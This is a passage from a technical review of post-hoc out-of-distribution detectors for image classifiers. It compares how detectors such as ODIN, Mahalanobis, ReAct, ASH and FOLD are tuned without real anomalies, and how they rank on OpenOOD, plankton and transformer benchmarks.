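| Classifier | Test anomalies | MSP | ODIN, real | ODIN, adversarial | Mahalanobis, real | Mahalanobis, adversarial |
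|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 70.8% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 82.7% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 97.2% | 91.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.9% | 96.7% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.5% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
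| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8% | 85.6% | 81.9% | 98.2% | 82.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector lost less than one point in most of the 18 combinations. Its large losses were with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, at 10 to 16 points on all three anomaly sets. With ID inputs as positives, its FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN did worse than MSP on house numbers with both ResNets in the table.

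Lee and colleagues write that their Mahalanobis detector, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms even ODIN tuned on real anomalies. This is true in most combinations, but not in the last four rows of the table. The Mahalanobis detector still beat MSP in every combination, so adversarial tuning always preserved part of the gain over MSP, and in many cases nearly all of it. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider adversarial tuning the more realistic test and use only results from it when they compare their method with tuned detectors.

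### Generalized ODIN: using familiar images alone

Hsu, Shen and colleagues, in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the anomalies from the tuning altogether. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000, since higher values had brought no further gain, and chose the size $\varepsilon$ of the pixel change from ID images $x$ held out of training:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x} S(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon)$$

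Here $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the image after a change of size $\varepsilon$. The rule picks whichever of six sizes raises the scores of ID images most. Hsu and colleagues relied on the earlier observation that the change raises ID scores more than anomaly scores, and argued that a large rise on ID images should therefore separate them from anomalies.

The rule doesn't measure that gap. A small $\varepsilon$ raises every image's score, so the rule in effect picks the largest $\varepsilon$ that does not overshoot. It could never have picked $\varepsilon = 0$, the setting that worked best for cropped LSUN scenes in ODIN's experiments.

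On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN with these settings had a higher AUROC than MSP on all eight anomaly sets. With CIFAR-10 as training data, its AUROC was lower than MSP's on five of the six sets of photographs (for example, 90.1% against 91.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet), though its FPR95 was usually better.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the rule on DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 object classes as photographs, sketches and quick drawings. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes and used the other half as anomalies. For the Mahalanobis detector, they gave all layers equal weight and chose the pixel change by the same rule. The last column is their own method, which changes the network. The table shows AUROC:

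| Anomalies: other classes shown as | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

MSP was the best of the four when the anomalies differed from the training data only in class. ODIN and Generalized ODIN gained most on the drawings, which also look different from the training data.

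Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc method. It trains the classifier with a new output structure, in which each logit is a ratio:

$$z_k(x) = \frac{u_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

The numerator $u_k$ compares the features with class $k$, for example by cosine similarity, and the denominator $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each image. The detection score is the largest $u_k$. With a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the cosine version lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 75.8%, so its detection results don't show what tuning on ID data can do for an existing classifier. The ODIN and Mahalanobis columns are better evidence of that.

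Macêdo and colleagues add that Hsu and colleagues used the same ID images to choose $\varepsilon$ and to measure detection, which may have inflated the results. The effect is probably small, since they used those images only to choose $\varepsilon$ from six possible values.

### Held-out classes

The known classes in the training data are another possible source of anomalies. For a network trained without the class "truck", pictures of trucks are anomalies. Mondal and colleagues built a general tuning method on this idea in February 2026.

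They did this because they had found, on both a DenseNet and a ResNet-18, that the ranking of detectors can change with the tuning set.

Their method works as follows:

1. Choose $M$ classes at random and train a new network, with the same architecture as the original, on the remaining classes. Repeat this $N$ times with different random choices.
2. For each new network, draw $S$ balanced samples of images from the classes it knows and the classes it has never seen.
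3. Search for the detector settings $\phi$ with the highest average AUROC over all networks and samples:

$$A_M(\phi) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,\,j} \text{AUROC}\big(\phi;\, f_i,\, D^{\text{in}}_{ij},\, D^{\text{out}}_{ij}\big)$$

4. Do the same for several values of $M$, draw fresh samples, and keep the $M$ and $\phi$ that score best on them.
5. Use the chosen settings on the original network, which knows all the classes.

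In the formula, $f_i$ is the $i$-th new network, and $D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$ and $D^{\text{out}}_{ij}$ are its $j$-th samples of known and unseen classes. Averaging over many random choices keeps one unusual class from determining the settings.

Mondal and colleagues expected held-out classes to be hard anomalies because images in those classes come from the same collection as the training data. They reasoned that a detector tuned on hard cases should also handle easy ones.

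### Noise, adversarial images and held-out classes compared

They tested three ways of tuning (noise, adversarial images and held-out classes) on five detectors and four ID datasets. Nearest neighbor, ReAct and ASH-B have one hyperparameter each, VRA has three and PLF has seven. For noise and adversarial images, they tried three strengths and picked one by the same procedure as for $M$. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR-100 and the five for ImageNet:

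| Detector | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, adversarial | CIFAR-100, held-out | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, adversarial | ImageNet, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| ReAct | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| ASH-B | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| VRA | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
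| PLF | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |

The CIFAR-100 classifier was a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet classifier a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, ASH-B ranks second of the five methods and PLF last after tuning on noise, and they swap places after tuning on held-out classes. ASH-B's performance hardly changes, but the methods ranked below it overtake it.

The detectors with more hyperparameters lost the most on CIFAR-100 when tuned on noise. Some individual results were worse than the averages suggest. On handwritten digits, PLF tuned on noise had an AUROC of 51.8%, close to chance, compared with 78.7% when tuned on held-out classes. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, VRA scored 71.8% when tuned on noise and 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. Tuning on adversarial images gave 85.7%, so the failure in that case was specific to noise.

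A poor choice of one hyperparameter can cause a failure this large. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbor score had an AUROC of 63.8% on iNaturalist after tuning on noise, compared with 86.4% after tuning on adversarial images. Only the number of neighbors $k$ differed. The gap was much smaller on textures, where the AUROCs were 95.3% and 97.1%. Noise is probably a poor guide to choosing $k$ because it lies so far from all training features that almost any value detects it.

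The ReAct results show that a substitute for real anomalies can suit one classifier and not another. Tuning ReAct on noise gave the best average of the three tuning sets on ImageNet, in line with what Sun and colleagues had found, but the worst on CIFAR-100.

Mondal and colleagues tested each of the five detectors on 27 combinations of classifier and test anomalies. Tuning on held-out classes gave the best AUROC in 22 of them for PLF, 17 for VRA, 15 for nearest neighbor, 13 for ReAct and only 4 for ASH-B. For nearest neighbor, many of the margins were below 0.1 points. The paper says PLF did best with held-out classes on all five test sets for the ImageNet ResNet-50, but its table shows this for only three. Tuning on noise gave better results on textures (95.4% against 90.3%) and slightly better results on OpenImage-O.

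The method for choosing the noise strength may also have put noise at a disadvantage against held-out classes. Choosing the strength with the highest AUROC selects the noise that is easiest to detect, which is the least useful for telling good settings from bad ones. A better rule could narrow the gap between noise and held-out classes.

### Held-out classes against supplied anomalies

A more demanding comparison is with the tuning anomalies that OpenOOD supplies. Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method can replace these "without an appreciable performance loss". The table shows average AUROC for the ImageNet ResNet-50:

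| Detector | Near-OOD, supplied | Near-OOD, held-out | Far-OOD, supplied | Far-OOD, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 71.1% | 71.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH-B | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

The conclusion is fair for the three detectors with one hyperparameter, but not for VRA and PLF. PLF gained 1.3 points on near-OOD inputs and lost 3.4 on far-OOD inputs. Plain energy, which needs no tuning, has a far-OOD AUROC of 89.5% in this setting, so PLF lost more than half of its far-OOD lead over energy. On CIFAR-10, PLF lost 3.0 points on near-OOD inputs and 2.0 on far-OOD inputs.

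For both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet, all five detectors did worse on far-OOD inputs when tuned on held-out classes instead of OpenOOD's tuning images, by 1.7 points on average, while the average near-OOD result was unchanged. This would be expected if detectors do best on anomalies that resemble their tuning set. Held-out ImageNet classes resemble near-OOD inputs, and OpenOOD's tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD test sets. The result is also evidence against the idea that detectors tuned on hard anomalies will do well on easy ones too.

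### The cost of retraining

The method requires training many networks. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 for CIFAR-10 (five values of $M$ with ten random choices each), 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for each architecture they tested on ImageNet. They report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, which can hardly include training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. They acknowledge that training so many networks is a limitation for transformers and language models.

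The detector is still post-hoc because the classifier in use keeps its weights. But the detector's user needs the full training set and the means to train on it, which rules out many classifiers that someone else trained.

Some of this computation may be avoidable, because the number of held-out classes, $M$, made little difference. On ImageNet-200, average AUROC varied by at most about one point between $M = 10$ and $M = 40$. The rule for choosing $M$ did not help much there. For ASH-B, PLF and nearest neighbor, it chose the value with the lowest average AUROC on the test anomalies among the four tried, about 0.9 points below the best. AUROC values for different $M$ are hard to compare because each $M$ defines a different detection task, and the highest AUROC may only reflect the easiest task.

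### AUTOFOLD: hiding a class instead of retraining

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from June 2026, imitates unknown classes without training any new network. Its detector, FOLD, first divides the features by a power of their length, $\tilde h = h / \lVert h \rVert^{\alpha}$, and computes the class probabilities $p_k$ from $\tilde h$. The score is based on the curvature of the energy function, which tends to be higher for anomalies. For a linear last layer with weight vectors $w_k$, and with the sign reversed so that familiar images score high, it works out to

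$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x) = \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2 - \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

This is minus the variance of the weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and falls when the probability is split between classes with very different weight vectors.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the length of the features counts, and a bad choice makes detection much worse. On ImageNet-200, FOLD has an average AUROC of 88.7% with a well-chosen $\alpha$ but 62.2% with $\alpha = 1$, the best setting for CIFAR-10.

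AUTOFOLD chooses $\alpha$ from labeled ID images. For an image of class $k$, it sets the logit of class $k$ to minus infinity and recomputes the score from the remaining logits, as if the classifier had not been trained on that class. It then picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the original scores from the masked ones, measured by AUROC computed for each class and averaged over classes. The search is fast because it reuses one pass through the network.

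The results table labels plain FOLD as having a "fixed" $\alpha$. According to the appendix, plain FOLD chose $\alpha$ from ten values using OpenOOD's tuning anomalies, so the two versions show what those anomalies are worth. FOLD-R adds ReAct's clipping:

| Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLD, supplied anomalies | 92.5% | 81.9% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
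| AUTOFOLD | 92.5% | 79.8% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| FOLD-R, supplied anomalies | 92.3% | 82.2% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| AUTOFOLD-R | 92.3% | 79.4% | 89.0% | 83.9% | 86.2% |

FOLD-R achieves the headline gain of 1.63 points over ReAct's 86.3%. The gain disappears when masking replaces supplied anomalies for tuning, although ReAct's result still depends on supplied anomalies. The paper describes AUTOFOLD's choice of $\alpha$ as near-optimal and illustrates this with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the two datasets where masking barely reduced performance.

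On CIFAR-100, the $\alpha$ chosen using masking suited only some anomalies. AUTOFOLD scored higher than FOLD on house numbers (87.4% against 85.7%) but lower on CIFAR-10 images (71.0% against 78.1%) and Places365 (72.4% against 79.4%). This is probably because masking changes only the logits. A masked image has the same feature vector as the original, whereas real anomalies often have shorter ones. $\alpha$ controls how much that difference in length counts, but masked images cannot be used to judge how useful it would be.

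Still, AUTOFOLD avoided the very poor settings, and it did slightly better than FOLD on three of four other ImageNet networks. Masking appears to be a safe way to get a reasonable $\alpha$, though it loses a point or two on some datasets.

### Methods with nothing to tune

A simpler response is to use a detector without hyperparameters. Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), energy and relative Mahalanobis distance all qualify. The OpenOOD classifiers allow a direct comparison with detectors whose settings came from substitutes. The energy and RAS results are from Guglielmo and Masana, those for relative Mahalanobis distance and AUTOFOLD from the FOLD paper, and the rest are averages of the results that Mondal and colleagues report for each test set:

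| Detector | Settings chosen with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nothing to choose | 90.0% | 80.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Nothing to choose | 91.4% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| RAS | Nothing to choose | 90.2% | 82.1% | 89.5% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| AUTOFOLD | Masked logits | 92.5% | 79.8% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
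| Nearest neighbor | Held-out classes | 92.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| ReAct | Held-out classes | 89.8% | 80.7% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| ASH-B | Held-out classes | 79.8% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| VRA | Held-out classes | 89.8% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| PLF | Held-out classes | 89.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

When the four activation-shaping methods are tuned on held-out classes instead of real anomalies, their average advantage over energy is small. None of them beats energy on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they lead it by 1 to 4 points. PLF, which has seven hyperparameters, does no better than ReAct, which has one. RAS has the highest average and requires no tuning.

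As with GradNorm's layer and norm, though, researchers usually choose the formula after comparing it with others, and the anomalies used in that comparison may influence their choice.

Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, provide a second example. Their score, JointEnergy, is for classifiers that can give an image several labels at once. It adds up a separate energy term for each label:

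$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \sum_k \log\big(1 + e^{z_k(x)}\big)$$

JointEnergy has no hyperparameters to tune, but one could instead sum the raw logits, sum the probabilities or take only the largest logit. The JointEnergy paper compared these options on the same ImageNet anomalies that gave its headline result. With a classifier trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, FPR95 was 33.5% for JointEnergy, 43.5% for the largest logit, 45.0% for summed probabilities and 95.5% for summed logits. On a second dataset, PASCAL-VOC, summed probabilities had a lower FPR95 than JointEnergy, 38.6% against 41.0%, but also a lower AUROC. Choosing a formula by FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC alone would therefore have favored summed probabilities over JointEnergy, even though neither has hyperparameters.

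Macêdo and colleagues list the absence of hyperparameter tuning among the advantages of IsoMax, which is not post-hoc because it is a training loss, based on distances between features and learned class centers. But the loss multiplies those distances by a constant during training, and they set the constant to 10 after experiments that included detection results. This choice seems harmless, because detection was about equally good for any value from 10 upward on every dataset and network they tried.

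How much a hidden choice matters thus depends on how sharply performance changes when that choice is varied, which researchers can report. RAS passes a partial check of this kind, because Guglielmo and Masana kept full RAS for every classifier. A designer fitting the method to each benchmark would have switched on CIFAR-10 to the version that only lowers activations, which did better there.

Designers also select a fixed formula only once, before publication, whereas every new user can tune a hyperparameter to fit the anomalies at hand, and can do so again on every new benchmark. Later tests on classifiers and anomalies that the designers never saw can then reveal how much of the formula's success came from that selection.

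## Results on common benchmarks with separate tuning data

A detector gets a fairer test when other researchers run it on classifiers its inventors did not choose and tune every method on the same anomalies, as in OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from major conferences and found that they did not use consistent anomaly sets, which made their results hard to compare.

### The protocol

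Version 1.5, from 2023, uses fixed classifiers. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times with the standard cross-entropy loss, and they report the mean and standard deviation over the runs. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision, so those results have no measure of spread.

Every post-hoc method then goes through the same steps:

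1. Set aside some ID test images for tuning, 1,000 for each CIFAR set and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K.
2. Add the tuning anomalies. These are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for the CIFAR classifiers, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet classifiers.
3. Try every setting on a fixed list and keep the one with the highest AUROC.
4. Run the detector with that setting on the remaining ID images and on each set of test anomalies, then average AUROC separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

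Each detector's settings are chosen from a short list, so it has little room to fit peculiarities of the anomalies used for tuning. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a study of 56 ImageNet classifiers that uses the OpenOOD software and protocol, searches eight combinations of settings for ODIN, 42 combinations for GEN, seven percentiles for ASH, six for ReAct and five values of $k$ for the nearest-neighbor score. It searches no settings for MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance or ViM.

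If shared software implements a method unfaithfully, that method is at a disadvantage in every comparison that uses the software. *One Model, Many Behaviors* uses a modified copy of OpenOOD because the copy's version of Gram, a score based on correlations between a network's channels, follows the original implementation. Gram's AUROC of 58.7% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, one of the lowest in the OpenOOD results, may therefore be partly due to OpenOOD's implementation.

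### No method wins everywhere

The table shows AUROC for six of the twenty post-hoc methods that Zhang and colleagues tested:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 80.3% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.6% | 81.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
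| ReAct | 87.1% | 81.9% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 82.4% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats MSP by more than 10 points on far-OOD inputs but by only 2 on near-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, it is almost 13 points worse than MSP. The nearest-neighbor score, in contrast, has the best near-OOD result of all twenty methods on CIFAR-10, 2.6 points above MSP, but falls 5 points below MSP on ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR-10 differences are much larger than the spread between training runs, which was about 0.2 points for the nearest-neighbor score and 1 point for ASH.

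The two ImageNet benchmarks share the same tuning anomalies and the same test anomalies, but ASH is 2 points better than MSP on near-OOD inputs for the ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 1 point worse for the ResNet-18 with 200 classes. A mismatch between tuning and test anomalies therefore cannot by itself explain this reversal, and the classifier and its classes must also matter.

MSP is hard to beat on near-OOD inputs. The next table counts how many of the other post-hoc methods had a higher average AUROC than MSP in the results of Zhang and colleagues:

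| Training data | Better than MSP on near-OOD | Better than MSP on far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| ImageNet-200 | 1 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| ImageNet-1K | 6 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Temperature scaling was the only method that beat MSP in all eight comparisons, though the gains were small, from less than 0.1 points to 2.3. It is MSP with the logits divided by a temperature that brings the probabilities closer to the classifier's actual accuracy. Choosing that temperature requires only labeled ID images.

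Zhang and colleagues say progress has been slower on near-OOD inputs because these inputs are harder to detect and because earlier researchers mostly used far-OOD sets to design and test their methods. The second reason suggests that the choice of formulas, as well as settings, has favored the kinds of anomalies that researchers had available.

### Early gains that did not carry over

ODIN's AUROC on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 is 5 points below MSP's under the OpenOOD protocol, despite ODIN's large early gains over MSP. In Guglielmo and Masana's results for individual anomaly sets, ODIN beats MSP only on handwritten digits (95.2% against 92.6%) and is 3 to 7 points worse on the other five sets. One of these is CIFAR-100, where Liang and colleagues had reported a moderate improvement in FPR95 with a different network.

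The list of settings searched may explain part of the reversal. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tunes ODIN over four temperatures from 1 to 1,000 but only two sizes of pixel change, 0.0014 and 0.0028, so the search never leaves the pixels unchanged. With $T = 1$ and no pixel change, ODIN is identical to MSP, so a search that included this pair would have done at least as well as MSP on the tuning anomalies. It would probably also have come close to MSP on the remaining Tiny ImageNet classes, where ODIN trails by 5.3 points. This explanation assumes that Zhang and colleagues searched the same list.

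The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector fell even further. With CIFAR-10 as training data, its AUROC on house numbers is 66.6% in the OpenOOD results, compared with 91.5% for MSP and the 99.1% that Lee and colleagues reported with matched tuning. It still detects handwritten digits almost perfectly (99.2%). Losing the matched tuning data probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Lee and colleagues still got 95.5% after tuning on adversarial images. The network and the implementation also differ.

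ASH's poor result on CIFAR-10 depends on which version of ASH one tests. The OpenOOD figures nearly match those that Guglielmo and Masana list for ASH-B. Averaging their results over the anomaly sets in each group gives:

| Version | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P (prune only) | 87.0% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| ASH-B (prune and equalize) | 75.4% | 78.2% | 95.8% |
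| ASH-S (prune and scale) | 80.3% | 79.5% | 96.5% |

ASH-P is the weakest version of ASH on ImageNet but by far the best on CIFAR-10. Comparing the versions on the tuning anomalies would probably have shown this, since ASH-P beats ASH-B by 12 points on the Tiny ImageNet test images, which come from the same collection. But the version is fixed in advance and the search covers only the percentile, so tuning cannot correct a poor choice of version.

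### How separate the tuning data are

Zhang and colleagues require tuning and test classes to differ. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they enforced this by taking 20 whole categories out of Tiny ImageNet. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes or other parts of the benchmark. For ImageNet, they state the same rule but report only that they picked 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, not whether they selected them by class.

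Even if the tuning and test images share no classes, the tuning images come from the same source as one of the test sets (Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR, OpenImage-O for ImageNet). Images from one source can have similar resolution, cropping and compression, so settings that suit the tuning images may also suit that test set for reasons unrelated to content.

If this gave tuned detectors a large advantage, they should gain most on the test set that shares a source with the tuning images. The ImageNet-1K results that Guglielmo and Masana list show the opposite. The table gives the gain in AUROC over plain energy:

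| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O (shared source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.7 points | 4.1 points | 2.8 points |
| ASH-S | 7.1 points | 9.2 points | 4.8 points |
| SCALE | 7.4 points | 8.9 points | 4.9 points |

All three methods gain least on OpenImage-O. Energy's AUROC is between 88% and 91% on all three sets, so the room for improvement was similar. This makes a large source effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because editing activations may help less on OpenImage-O.

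Mondal and colleagues' experiment with held-out ImageNet classes gives a better estimate of how much the supplied anomalies help. Without those anomalies, ASH-B and ReAct kept most of their far-OOD lead over MSP, while the methods with three and seven hyperparameters lost about 3 points.

None of these results isolates the effect of keeping the tuning classes separate from the test classes. Isolating it would require two tuning runs with images from the same source, one with the test classes and one with different classes, and nobody seems to have published such a pair. The closest evidence comes from methods that are not post-hoc, because they train the classifier on example anomalies. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues built a training set of anomalies from the 800 ImageNet categories that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203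 categories related to CIFAR, which left 597.

One of these methods, Outlier Exposure, used this set to raise near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from MSP's 80.3% to 88.3%, the best result in the comparison. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.4%, above MSP's 77.8% but below several methods trained without anomalies, one of which reached 88.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between the training anomalies and Tiny ImageNet. Similar images thus helped a lot even though their classes differed. The benefit should be much smaller when the anomalies are used only to choose among a few settings, as in post-hoc tuning, than when they are used to train millions of weights.

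### The benchmark in 2026

The 2023 figures omit several newer methods. OpenOOD has a public leaderboard to which researchers can submit results, and two papers from 2026 combine its entries with results of their own. These are the papers on Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), by Guglielmo and Masana, and on the bounding-box score, by Yahiaoui and colleagues. The table shows AUROC for both new methods and for SCALE, with two of the older scores for reference:

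| Score | Supplied anomalies used | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | Yes | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| SCALE | Yes | 82.6% | 86.5% | 81.3% | 96.5% |
| RAS | No | 88.4% | 91.2% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| Bounding boxes | No | 90.7% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 95.1% |

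(Yahiaoui and colleagues give 84.84% for SCALE on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10. This is probably a copying error, because they give exactly the same figure for ImageNet-200. The table uses the average of the results that Guglielmo and Masana list.)

SCALE outperforms ASH-B on ImageNet-1K, by 3 points on near-OOD inputs and less than 1 point on far-OOD inputs. Like ASH-B, it is weak on CIFAR-10, where it is about 5 points below MSP on near-OOD inputs. Near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 has barely improved since 2022, as the bounding-box method is only 0.1 points ahead of the nearest-neighbor score.

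AdaSCALE, a 2026 extension of SCALE, adapts the percentile to each image according to how much the activations shift when the pixels change slightly, which requires an extra backward pass. In the comparison by Guglielmo and Masana, its two versions have average AUROCs of 91.6% and 91.4% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 90.4% for SCALE and 84.0% for energy. But on CIFAR-10 they reach only 86.7% and 77.8%, below energy's 90.0%.

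The bounding-box score is the most consistent of the newer methods in the table. One version reached a far-OOD AUROC of 95.1% on ImageNet-200, compared with 94.0% for SCALE, and on CIFAR-100 it also outperformed every method Yahiaoui and colleagues tested it against. They say that performance varied so little with the settings that they could do without the supplied tuning anomalies. This is good evidence that strong far-OOD results do not require tuning on anomalies.

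The method used by Yahiaoui and colleagues may still have involved tuning. They monitored two convolutional layers for the CIFAR classifiers but only one for the ImageNet classifiers, so someone had to choose the number of layers for each benchmark. OpenOOD's test sets have also been public for years, and the protocol cannot prevent earlier results on them from influencing the design of a new score.

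### Plankton in Daya Bay

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the OpenOOD protocol to a practical problem that the methods' designers did not have in mind, using 92 categories of underwater images from Daya Bay in southern China. The classifier must recognise 54 categories that matter for routine monitoring, including jellyfish, which can clog the cooling system of a nuclear power plant.

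The anomalies fall into three groups. The near-OOD group has 26 categories of less important plankton and larvae. The second has 12 categories of bubbles, particles, body fragments and similar clutter. The third has seven general image collections, such as CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers, with images that a camera in the bay would never record.

They tested 22 post-hoc methods on nine network architectures, each trained three times. The table shows AUROC for six of the methods:

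| Score | Other plankton (near-OOD) | Bubbles and particles | General images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.26% | 97.57% | 99.97% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40% | 96.67% | 99.98% |
| Nearest neighbor | 94.85% | 95.17% | 98.13% |
| Energy | 94.73% | 87.53% | 94.05% |
| MSP | 94.41% | 93.54% | 87.58% |
| ASH | 91.86% | 91.89% | 74.20% |

ViM, which combines energy with a penalty for features in unusual directions, did best on both groups that occur in the bay. It beat MSP by 1.9 points on other plankton and by 4.0 on bubbles and particles. Mahalanobis distance was best on the general images, by 0.01 points. The gain over MSP was largest there, at 12 points, but this group matters least in practice.

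A user could not have predicted this ranking from OpenOOD's results. On near-OOD inputs, ViM is 5 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 and 4 points worse on ImageNet-1K. ASH, the best of the 2023 methods on ImageNet-1K, is worse than MSP on all three plankton groups.

Han and colleagues report each method's result on the architecture where it did best on the test anomalies, chosen separately for the near-OOD and far-OOD tests. ViM's results, for example, come from two different DenseNets. Choosing the best of several networks after the test makes every method look better than it would in use. Methods whose results vary a lot between networks should benefit most. Han and colleagues list ASH and ReAct among these variable methods and ViM among the stable ones, so ViM's first place is probably not a product of the selection.

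Han and colleagues split the ID images into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 8:1:1 and tuned the methods on the validation set, but where they describe the split, they do not say which anomalies they added for tuning. The choice of anomalies matters little for comparing ViM with MSP if they followed OpenOOD's usual search, which does not tune any settings for either method. It could matter for ASH, ReAct and ODIN.

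The size of the improvement also depends on how many familiar organisms the operator is willing to miss. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ViM accepts 23% of the other plankton and 14% of bubbles and particles, while MSP accepts 35% and 37%. With a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images, ViM accepts 64% of the other plankton and MSP 71%. Plain energy does better than both, at 57%, although its AUROC is lower than ViM's.

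## Results when the classifier or the test anomalies change

OpenOOD's main results come from ResNets, and the plankton study showed that a ranking from one set of classifiers may not hold for another. Other researchers have tested a wider range of classifiers, or replaced the test anomalies with sets built to remove a particular flaw.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tests 15 earlier post-hoc scores in the OpenOOD framework on four ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table shows AUROC for eight of the scores, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. CADRef, the only one not introduced earlier, measures how far an input's features are from those typical of a class.

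| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| GEN | 83.3% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| ReAct | 85.5% | 83.6% | 77.5% | 81.9% |
| SCALE | 88.9% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 80.6% | 90.3% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 82.4% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| CADRef | 88.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 85.4% |

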